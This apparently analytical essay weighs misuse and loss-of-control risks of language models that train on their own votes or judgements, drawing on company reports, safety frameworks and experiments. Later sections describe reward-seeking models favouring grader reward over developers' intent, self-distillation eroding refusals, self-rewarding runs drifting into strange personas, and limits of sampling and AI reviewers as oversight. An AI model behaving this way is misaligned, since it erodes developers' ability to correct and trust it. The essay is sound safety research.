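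Removing only some of the training data on a subject may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two models differ in other ways, but the result is unsurprising because half the documents on a subject can still contain most of its facts.

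Hacking is harder to filter out. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version of the model trained with no data removed solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version, trained without the cyberattack material, solved 81%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since the older Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

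The result probably differs from biology because Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and a model that can read code, write programs and test them can work out much of hacking for itself. An automatic check could then help it recover more of what the filter removed. Moonshot did not measure how quickly that would happen, since it compared two finished models and did not try to retrain the filtered one.

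### Whether the added risk is small

The main argument against worrying about feedback-free methods is that attackers already have easier options. Wallace and colleagues reasoned this way about releasing gpt-oss. On most of their biology tests, some other open model did about as well as gpt-oss, and even the version they had made as dangerous as possible was generally weaker than OpenAI's o3. They concluded that the release added little risk.

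A few extra points from self-training would change little for attackers who can download the stronger models now available. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies judged it able to attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone had given it instructions and initial access. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better than K3 at exploiting flaws. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so some of the ability Moonshot removed was available elsewhere.

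This argument is persuasive for refusals, which attackers can already remove, and for skills for which labels are easy to buy. It is weaker where expert labels are scarce and the model has the relevant knowledge. It is weakest for training with automatic checks, because a stronger open model gives such training a better starting point. Comparisons with existing models can also make gradual change hard to notice. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little. The same could happen with a series of training methods.

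An experiment could measure the added risk. Researchers would remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so that refusals didn't hide its abilities, and use the same amount of computing on each of four copies. They would prompt the first as well as they could, fine-tune the second on public labelled data, train the third on its own majority-vote answers, and train the fourth against an automatic check. They would then test every copy on the same harmless stand-in tasks. The ability added by feedback-free training is the difference between the third copy's score and the better of the first two copies' scores. Repeating the experiment with a model whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous material would show whether self-training can restore the missing knowledge.

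The tests would need care because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's four-option biology questions. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the models' scores often rose, possibly because they had learned to exploit patterns in the questions. A self-trained model could likewise score higher without having recovered dangerous knowledge. Researchers should also measure refusals before and after self-training, using a copy of the model that still refuses harmful requests. Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement procedures focus on capability gains and seldom also test whether constraints survive in the same system.

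If the self-trained copy did no better than the prompted and fine-tuned ones, the added risk for those tasks would be small. If it did clearly better in a field where labels are scarce, feedback-free methods would have removed a real obstacle to misuse.

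## Whether these methods bring loss of control closer

Misuse needs a person who wants to cause harm. Loss of control can happen to developers who want nothing of the kind. The worry about feedback-free training is that human feedback does more than raise a model's score, so developers who drop it may also lose a safeguard. The argument has four steps:

1. Human feedback slows training and makes people read what the model writes.
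2. Without it, training can run faster than people can check the results.
3. Errors that nobody catches in one round carry over into the next.
4. Meanwhile the model becomes more capable, which makes it harder to correct.

People who write about recursive self-improvement make similar arguments. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that rare misaligned behaviour could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "When AI begins to build itself", adds that societies usually strengthen their safeguards as a danger becomes visible. It argues that self-improvement could move too fast for that, and that automation makes people less likely to notice the danger. Both discuss AI systems that do AI research, so the argument may work differently for a model that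 trains on its own votes.

### What people notice while labelling

Someone who compares 5,000 pairs of answers to judge a model's arithmetic has to read 10,000 responses, and may notice along the way that the model has started to flatter users. Using a majority vote among the model's own answers instead can remove this chance to notice problems, because nobody has to read the responses.

However, people already skip much of this inspection in ordinary training. They usually label a limited number of pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on those labels scores the answers in the main training run, as one did for the assistants that Wen and colleagues trained.

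Developers of a feedback-free system can also read a sample of its output. Someone who reads 3,000 random responses has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one response in 1,000, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that occurs in one in 100,000. Readers also have to recognise the fault, which they can't do if a trait passes between models through lists of numbers. Inspection is still possible without labels, but the company has to decide to pay for it, whereas a company that buys labels gets some reading as a by-product.

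### Speed and the time for checking

Suppose a company's round of improvement takes ten weeks, with six for labelling, two for computation and two for checking the new model. Without labelling, the round takes four weeks, and checking takes up half of it instead of a fifth. If the company wants to go faster still, checking is the obvious step to cut, which would bring the round down to two weeks.

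This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, which holds that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff and models were producing more code. As long as people insist on checking, they limit how far training can get ahead of them, but each check delays more work as everything else speeds up.

Competition adds to the pressure to continue. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to analyse when a party should start recursive self-improvement if another party faces the same decision. He also argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

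Models can do some of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, the company found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public chat site and missed the rest. An AI reviewer can also accept another model's errors, as Zhou's panel of judges often did.

Computing power also limits the pace, and feedback-free methods often need more of it because they sample many answers to each question. For AI research as a whole, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$ matter equally:

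$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}.$$

If $C$ stays fixed, ten times the labour gives only about 3.2 times the progress. Feedback-free training saves the labour of writing labels but doesn't make experiments cheaper.

A closed loop also tends to stop producing improvements before the model can get ahead of the people overseeing it, so running the loop faster would mainly bring it to its limit sooner. Concern about speed is more justified in programming, where automatic tests can replace people for many rounds and keep supplying new information. Those tests check whether the code works, and they would not reveal that the model had become more willing to write malware.

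### How errors carry over

An error can pass to a later model through its parameters, its training text, the judge that scores its answers or the code that trains it. Zuo and colleagues' loop carries over every change to the parameters, while Qiu and colleagues' method carries over only the answers. If a company trains a successor from scratch, the error can't pass through the parameters, but it can still pass through text or code that the old model wrote.

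An inherited error does not have to grow. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of a fault by $r$, and a check then removes a share $c$ of it. The fault grows only if

$$r(1-c) > 1.$$

If each round multiplies a fault by $r = 1.5$ before the check, the check has to remove more than a third of the fault each round to shrink it. If it removes half, a fault that starts in 1% of responses falls to about 0.06% after ten rounds. If it removes a fifth, the fault rises to about 6%. In the self-distillation loop of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, $r$ exceeded one for a loss of refusals, though the increase stopped when they froze the teacher. Nobody has measured $r$, or the share $c$ that the check removes, for a leading model in ordinary development. The check also can't remove faults it doesn't detect, such as a wrong concept that fits the model's other answers.

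The claim that errors carry over is the best-supported step in the argument that feedback-free training brings loss of control closer, because the same model often makes the errors and is supposed to catch them. A fixed judge or an outside filter may be a fairly easy remedy.

### Correcting a more capable model

A modest gain in accuracy does little to make a model harder to correct. A small model that solves 40% of a set of competition problems instead of 13% is just as easy to switch off. Developers can also keep earlier versions and return to one.

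Going back to an earlier version of the model works only if somebody notices the problem before the model has done lasting damage. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic therefore assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It judges that its safeguards are likely to mitigate the catastrophic harms it considers from both kinds of threat when the threats arise inside the company. It also argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting unnoticed, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

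The danger depends mostly on which model is trained without external feedback. Training a leading model this way could matter a great deal if it already works with little supervision, even if it gained few points of accuracy, because a small change in its dispositions would affect a large amount of work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he has an interest in presenting the risk as manageable. Still, removing external feedback affects how carefully developers train a model far more directly than it affects the other two factors.

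Greater capability might also help with control. Anthropic thinks well-aligned models might find solutions to the alignment problem that people have not found, or halt development if they found none. It also thinks people might be unable to build tools that distinguish this outcome from one in which misalignment compounds.

### What AI companies report

The coding agents described in the companies' reports get abundant outside feedback. They run programs, read error messages, measure how long training takes and follow directions from researchers. The reports are therefore only indirect evidence about training without such feedback. They can show how quickly human involvement in development is shrinking and whether checking keeps up, but not what happens when a model learns from its own judgement.

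#### Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code.

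Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. In a recurring test, it must make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

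Some of Anthropic's evidence relies on a model's judgement of its own family. To test research judgement, the company took 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's own step. It preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 in 51% of cases and that of the best model from April 2026 in 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore did not simply favour Claude, but it may still have had a smaller bias. A company that measured its progress mostly in this way would face the problem Pan and colleagues found in self-graded essays, where scores rose faster than quality.

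#### METR's assessment

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

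Their published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. One such factor may be a change in the models themselves. Epoch AI separately found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

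Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' labour. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, whose growth has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments, so the effect on labour must be larger still. She estimates that this effect was four to nine times at first and is perhaps ten times now, because ideas get harder to find.

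Her estimate is very sensitive to METR's figure. If algorithms and training compute contributed equally to past progress, and AI caused all of the acceleration, an overall speed-up of $s$ requires algorithms to improve $2s-1$ times as fast. In her model, this requires $(2s-1)^2$ times as much labour. That is 9 times as much for $s = 2$, but about 2.6 times for METR's low figure of 1.3 and 25 times for its high figure of 3. The published data are consistent with either a modest improvement in researchers' tools or a transformation of their work.

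Most of the evidence that might narrow this range is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic withheld the analysis behind that finding. One of the main replies to the loss-of-control argument is that computing power and experiment time limit the pace, but without the redacted evidence outsiders can't judge how strongly they do.

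Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Knowing that division would have helped show whether the effort spent on checking was growing along with the effort spent on new abilities. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

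#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. AI systems run the experiments, and people direct them. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the number of days' work its agents do per researcher rose elevenfold in five months. This figure measures how much the agents work, not how much their work improves the models. As the amount of work per researcher grows, a researcher is less likely to look closely at any particular experiment.

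Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. In an interview published by the *Financial Times* on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the recent Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not claim that the process runs without people.

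These accounts can both be true. AI might speed up tasks such as debugging and tuning enough to bring releases forward, while large training runs still limit the pace of the whole process. Google released the four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so the interview also covers models that came after the October report. But the October finding is the better evidence about acceleration up to that point, because a safety report has a defined question and a method, whereas an executive in an interview can use "recursive self-improvement" for almost any help from AI.

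Faisal lists generating training data among the jobs that AI systems now do for researchers. Of the companies' work, this is the closest to the methods that Huang, Zuo and Qiu study. Whether it counts as feedback-free depends on who or what selects the data to keep, which is unclear from the accounts from Google.

### The sceptical case

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Tech Policy Press essay, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the companies' results point to runaway improvement. He argues that the benchmarks behind METR's estimate favour problems whose answers a computer can check. Companies train models on problems of this kind, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so high scores show real skill at coding and mathematics but not the other abilities that research requires. METR partly agrees, since it limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and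 calls the link to wider abilities uncertain. Salvaggio also describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, though METR says it took no payment beyond free use of the models.

He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model share the same training, so they converge on similar tasks and answers unless something supplies variety. The experiments on feedback-free training support this, since those loops level off, collapse or lose rare solutions. But companies don't run closed loops, because their agents get new information every time a program crashes or a training run finishes. The comparison is therefore a good objection to feedback-free improvement but a weaker one to automated research.

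His strongest evidence against automated research is a study in which agents tried to answer questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning failed approaches. Anthropic's result on strong research decisions, where Claude's suggestion won only about a fifth of the time, also supports his view.

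Anthropic replies that progress in AI rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Most of it comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if models never learn to choose good problems, people who hand everything else over to them could direct far more work. That would speed up research while keeping people involved, though each person would have more to supervise.

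Poor judgement in the models makes an explosive rise in capability less likely, but this is only partly reassuring about loss of control. An agent that doesn't recognise a failed approach may also fail to recognise that it has trained a successor badly, and a company in a hurry might still leave it unsupervised.

### What triggers the companies' safeguards

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards or further assessment. The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is 3.4, in effect since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for AI research has two conditions. Progress in capabilities must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than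 from growth in computing power or other inputs.

A threshold based on pace is hard to apply, as the history of this one shows. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of staff. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

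METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. A document from the day before had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The early warning may therefore have come about four months late, even though outside assessors worked inside the company for part of that time.

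OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its highest level for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. A company would reach this level by building an agent better than human research scientists, or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Google's framework is also based on what models can do. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes it as a set of protocols for severe risks from high-impact capabilities, and lists machine-learning research as one of four areas of concern. The framework also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

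None of these thresholds depends on whether a model learned from people, from a code executor or from its own votes. Anthropic's second condition comes closest, because it depends on what caused the acceleration. But a company could meet it with models trained entirely on human labels, and would not meet it by training a model only on the model's own judgement unless research sped up.

The training method matters in Anthropic's assessment of risk. In its August report, Anthropic argues that the processes used to train its models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. If the company moved to training without external feedback, it would have to make that argument again for a process with less outside correction. The new method would be evidence in a risk assessment, but adopting it would not itself trigger one.

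### Where else to draw the line

*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson, opens a series on governing self-improving AI from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A line based on configuration could depend on how people have set up the process, such as what an AI system may change and who approves the result, as well as on the model's skill.

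The Huxiu article makes a more detailed proposal of this kind. It criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for starting from capability and catastrophic risk without dividing up the self-improvement loop. It sorts development into five levels:

- Ordinary help with research needs no extra limits.
- Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal requires isolation and records.
- Systems that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure need restricted resources and outside tests.
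- Systems that do most of the research need a licence and continuous audits.
- Full recursive self-improvement without supervision would be forbidden in principle.

It also proposes separating the stages of evaluation so that one system can't complete the loop alone, and having people approve every major change. This rule would apply directly to feedback-free training, because in majority voting or self-grading the model being trained also supplies the judgement. The table compares the rule with a threshold based on the pace of research.

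| Process | Threshold on pace | Rule that separates judging from training |
|---|---|---|
| A small model trains on its own majority votes | Not triggered | Broken |
| A leading model trains on its own judgement but does not speed up research | Not triggered | Broken |
| Research agents double the pace of progress, and outside tests decide which changes stay | Triggered | Kept |

A threshold on the pace of research would not catch a leading model whose dispositions drift while research continues at its usual speed. A rule about models judging their own work would apply equally to a dangerous system and to a student's experiment with a small model, and it could permit very fast automated research as long as the tests came from outside. The rule should therefore cover only models above a set level of capability. A company that trained such a model on the model's own judgements would have to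 test its accuracy and refusals before and after training, using labels from another source.

Such a test needs far fewer labels than training does. With 400 labelled questions, a developer can usually measure an accuracy near 50% to within about five percentage points. Such testing is hardest on tasks for which nobody can supply reliable labels, which are also the tasks where feedback-free training is most attractive.

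## The case that understanding the mechanism reduces the risk

In their impact statement, Qiu and colleagues say that coherence optimisation could make models more reliable by finding and resolving contradictions, and that their theory describes what self-improvement methods optimise. They accept that any method that improves capabilities could help someone misuse a model or contribute to loss of control. But they think the value of "mechanistic understanding" outweighs the risk from capability gains that existing methods have "already mostly exhausted".

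Canavan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They hope their results will make people more cautious about new methods that need no labels. They also warn that a method could pass every test in their own datasets and still fail on a real task for an unforeseen reason, which nobody would notice without labels. Their statement doesn't mention misuse or loss of control. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think developers are about to hand AI development over to AI systems, and they expect surprising behaviour to become more common and more serious. They argue for studying recursive training more closely. Zhao and colleagues also concluded from Absolute Zero's "uh-oh moment" that the method still needs oversight.

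Qiu and colleagues' verdict goes further than these warnings, and they give a reason for it but don't estimate either side. Impact statements are weak evidence in any case, because people who have just finished a paper usually want to publish it. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gives authors a stock sentence to use if they think no consequence needs special mention, so silence about a risk may mean very little.

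The field is also small. Qiu helped write Shrivastava and colleagues' critical re-examination of internal coherence maximisation (ICM), and Jiaxin Wen, ICM's first author, later worked on repairing alignment failures. It is healthy that people who build these methods also look for their faults, but they are not independent judges.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, mostly about automated AI research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about how soon it would happen and how to govern it, though almost all favoured rules based on transparency. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. The interviews show that worry about self-improving AI is common among experts, but they don't settle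 whether to publish a theory of how majority voting works.

### Four claims in one sentence

Qiu and colleagues' verdict depends on four claims, two of which they leave unstated:

1. Feedback-free methods carry some risk.
2. Existing methods have already delivered most of the capability gain.
3. Understanding how the methods work makes them safer.
4. Developers will apply that understanding before the harm happens.

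The claim that there is some risk is easy to accept, since it holds for almost any research that makes models more capable. The other three depend on each other, and a rough calculation shows how. Let $H$ be the expected harm from feedback-free methods once somebody has developed them fully, and $e$ the share of that harm that existing methods already make possible. Let $v$ be the share that a good theory could prevent, and $q$ the chance that developers apply the theory in time. Without the theory, the expected harm is $eH$. If publishing the theory also lets people develop the methods fully, the expected harm becomes $(1-qv)H$. Publishing then reduces harm only if

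$$qv > 1 - e.$$

If existing methods account for 90% of the harm and developers have a 50% chance of applying the theory in time, publishing it reduces the risk only if the theory can prevent more than 20% of the harm. If existing methods account for only half of the harm, publishing at the same 50% chance would not reduce the risk even if the theory could prevent all of it. If the chance of timely use is below 10%, publishing does not reduce the risk even when existing methods account for 90% of the harm.

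Nobody has measured these quantities. The test also leaves out the ordinary benefits of more accurate models, and it is too strict if others would soon have found the rest of the gain anyway. But it shows how much the argument depends on the claim that the gain is mostly used up.

### Whether existing methods have used up the gain

The phrase "already mostly exhausted" can be read narrowly, to mean that this particular paper adds little to what people could already do, or broadly, to mean that feedback-free methods have little left to gain, whoever develops them.

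Someone who wanted a stronger model for a harmful purpose would have learned little from Qiu and colleagues' algorithm. It uses Gibbs sampling, which dates from 1984, and they don't claim that the sampler or the proof that it converges is new. Another team had already used a variant in 2023 to find worked examples for prompts, and Karan and Du applied a related sampling method to language models in 2025. On grade-school mathematics, the new procedure mostly recovered an ability that a better prompt would also bring out.

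The broad reading is harder to defend because the paper contains reasons to doubt it. Qiu and colleagues describe their algorithm as simple and easy to scale, and unlike ICM it can handle free-form answers. Their theory suggests using far more unlabelled questions than earlier experiments did, and those experiments already produced strong results. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend versions based on training, which can handle many more questions than fit in a prompt.

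They expect the largest gains when coherence optimisation approaches the scale of pretraining. A large reasoning model would think at length about everything in its pretraining data and look for the set of beliefs that best explains all of it. They compare this to special relativity, which grew out of a conflict between the fixed speed of light and the accepted account of fast-moving objects.

Einstein didn't need a new measurement to find the conflict, but he needed observations and equations that other people had produced. Similarly, a closed loop can't supply facts that are missing from its data, but it might connect facts that nobody has connected, and some of those connections could be valuable or dangerous. No experiment has tested this at anything close to the proposed scale. Qiu and colleagues' main experiment used 100 questions at a time.

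The computation required gives some idea of who could try this. Suppose the pretraining data contains 10 trillion tokens, split into 10 billion passages of 1,000 tokens each. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about every passage, one round produces another 10 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so a round would take about a third as much as the original pretraining. Forty rounds, the number in the small experiment, would take about 13 times as much as the pretraining, not counting any retraining between rounds.

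A lone attacker couldn't afford this, but a leading AI company might pay for a few rounds. If large gains remain at that scale, they therefore matter more for loss of control inside companies than for misuse by outsiders. The models that improved would also be the ones whose dispositions matter most.

Qiu and colleagues can't fully maintain both that coherence optimisation could discover much more at pretraining scale and that existing methods have already exhausted the gain. If existing methods have exhausted it, the hope for larger gains is probably wrong. The two views are compatible only if read narrowly, to mean that the paper adds little today but points to a direction in which somebody with enough computing power might find more.

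### What the theories have predicted

A theory that predicts failures offers more protection than one that only explains them afterwards. The best predictions about self-training so far concern capability. Researchers can measure Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap before training to get a rough forecast of how much accuracy a model will gain. The sharpening theory predicts that a model will become more reliable on problems it can already solve without solving many new ones, which is roughly what the experiments found. A proof by He and colleagues shows that majority voting converges on the answer the model was initially most likely to give, whether or not it is correct.

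The advice on how to avoid collapse has come more from trial and error than from understanding the mechanism. He et al. tried several training set sizes, found that small sets stay stable, and explained the result afterwards. Qiu et al. suggest using a *ternary search* to decide when to stop coherence optimisation or how many questions to use. A developer tries the settings one third and two thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the worse setting, and repeats. Narrowing 1,000 possible settings to one takes about 17 steps and up to 34 training runs.

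The search works only if performance rises to a single peak and then falls, and if random variation between runs doesn't hide the difference between two settings. Each comparison also requires external feedback. Developers can learn from the theory that training does harm beyond some point, but not where that point is.

Predictions about safety are much weaker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that a mature understanding of alignment "should predict surprising results like ours in advance", and that the field doesn't have one. Coherence theory came fairly close, since it implies that a small flaw in a model's dispositions can grow under repeated optimisation. But nobody could have used it to predict that the word "Excellent" would weaken a model's refusals while "Do not help with my request" would not.

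Abdel Sadek and colleagues did build a tool that predicts the effect of individual training prompts. They take a set of $n$ harmful requests $x_i$. For each one, they collect an unsafe answer $y_i^+$ from a model that has already lost its refusals and a safe answer $y_i^-$ from the original model. They then define

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{|y_i^+|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{|y_i^-|}\right],$$

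which is higher when the model with parameters $\theta$ leans more towards the unsafe answers. Dividing by the length of each answer stops long answers from counting for more. Next, they calculate how one self-distillation update on a harmless prompt would change the parameters, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The prompt's score is

$$s = \nabla J(\theta)^{\top}(\theta' - \theta),$$

an estimate of how much that update would raise $J$. They recalculate the scores as training goes on, because the effect of a prompt depends on the current state of the model.

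The scores were better at finding harmless prompts that weaken refusals than at filtering them out, because Phi-4 became more compliant even on the prompts that scored safest. The method also needs a model that has already gone wrong to supply the unsafe answers, so it can help a developer avoid a known failure but not one nobody has seen yet.

### Why traits spread during training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a more general attempt at prediction. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They argue that people currently discuss these pressures mostly in words, and that measuring them would let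 people compare and test each other's arguments. Developers could then deal with the cause of a bad trait instead of training it away afterwards.

A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the basic idea. Let $p$ be the share of a model's responses that have some trait, such as flattery. Suppose each small update makes responses more probable in proportion to their reward. Then the share changes by about

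$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and the two averages are the rewards of responses with and without the trait. Biologists use an equation of the same form for the spread of a gene. Flattery spreads if flattering responses earn more on average, even if nobody meant to reward flattery.

In a hypothetical majority-vote loop, 10% of responses initially flatter the user. Flattering responses match the majority answer 70% of the time, and other responses match it 60% of the time. If every round doubles the weight of responses that match, the odds of flattery rise by about 6% a round. After 20 rounds, 27% of responses are flattering, provided the match rates stay the same.

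This kind of calculation is promising for feedback-free training because it needs no answer key. The developer can compute the votes from the model's own answers and needs only a way to recognise flattery. A sample of 10,000 responses would clearly show a ten-point difference. But the developer has to think of checking for flattery first. The simple equation also leaves out traits that spread because many behaviours share the same parameters, and it doesn't apply to progressive misalignment, where the loop has no reward.

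#### Models that seek reward

Apollo Research and its co-authors focus particularly on *reward-seeking*, where a model learns to pursue whatever gives it reward instead of the task. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including doing whatever the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The variety needed grows roughly as a fixed power of how rare reward-seeking is at the start.

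The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it means researchers can't yet say which models will become reward-seekers.

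It is also unclear how these results apply to feedback-free training. If variety encourages reward-seeking, optimising coherence over all the pretraining data would be close to the worst case. But coherence optimisation by sampling isn't reinforcement learning, and it has no separate grader whose scores the model could learn to maximise. In a loop where a model grades itself, it would have to learn to produce outputs that it then grades highly.

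#### The same training, sixty different results

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters rewarded itself. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas, and after each answer it chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. In half the runs, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, he only asked for a grade. The model earned extra for naming a valid number, but not for naming a high one.

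All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models were very different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one answered like a Party loyalist, and others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to call its answer a complete draft that deserved full marks. The untrained model always denied being conscious, but many of the trained ones said they were. Some of those said "yes" to almost any question.

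Zhong warns that he didn't test most of his design choices, and a loop that trains on questions about the self without any criteria leaves unusually wide room for drift. Even so, the result is a problem for the claim that understanding makes these methods safe. Researchers could know exactly what this training optimises and still not know which personality a given run would produce, because chance differences early in training seem to decide it. A theory might predict the range of outcomes, but a developer would still have to test each finished model, because tests on a few earlier runs could miss a rare outcome. If 5% of runs produce a dangerous personality, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in any of ten test runs.

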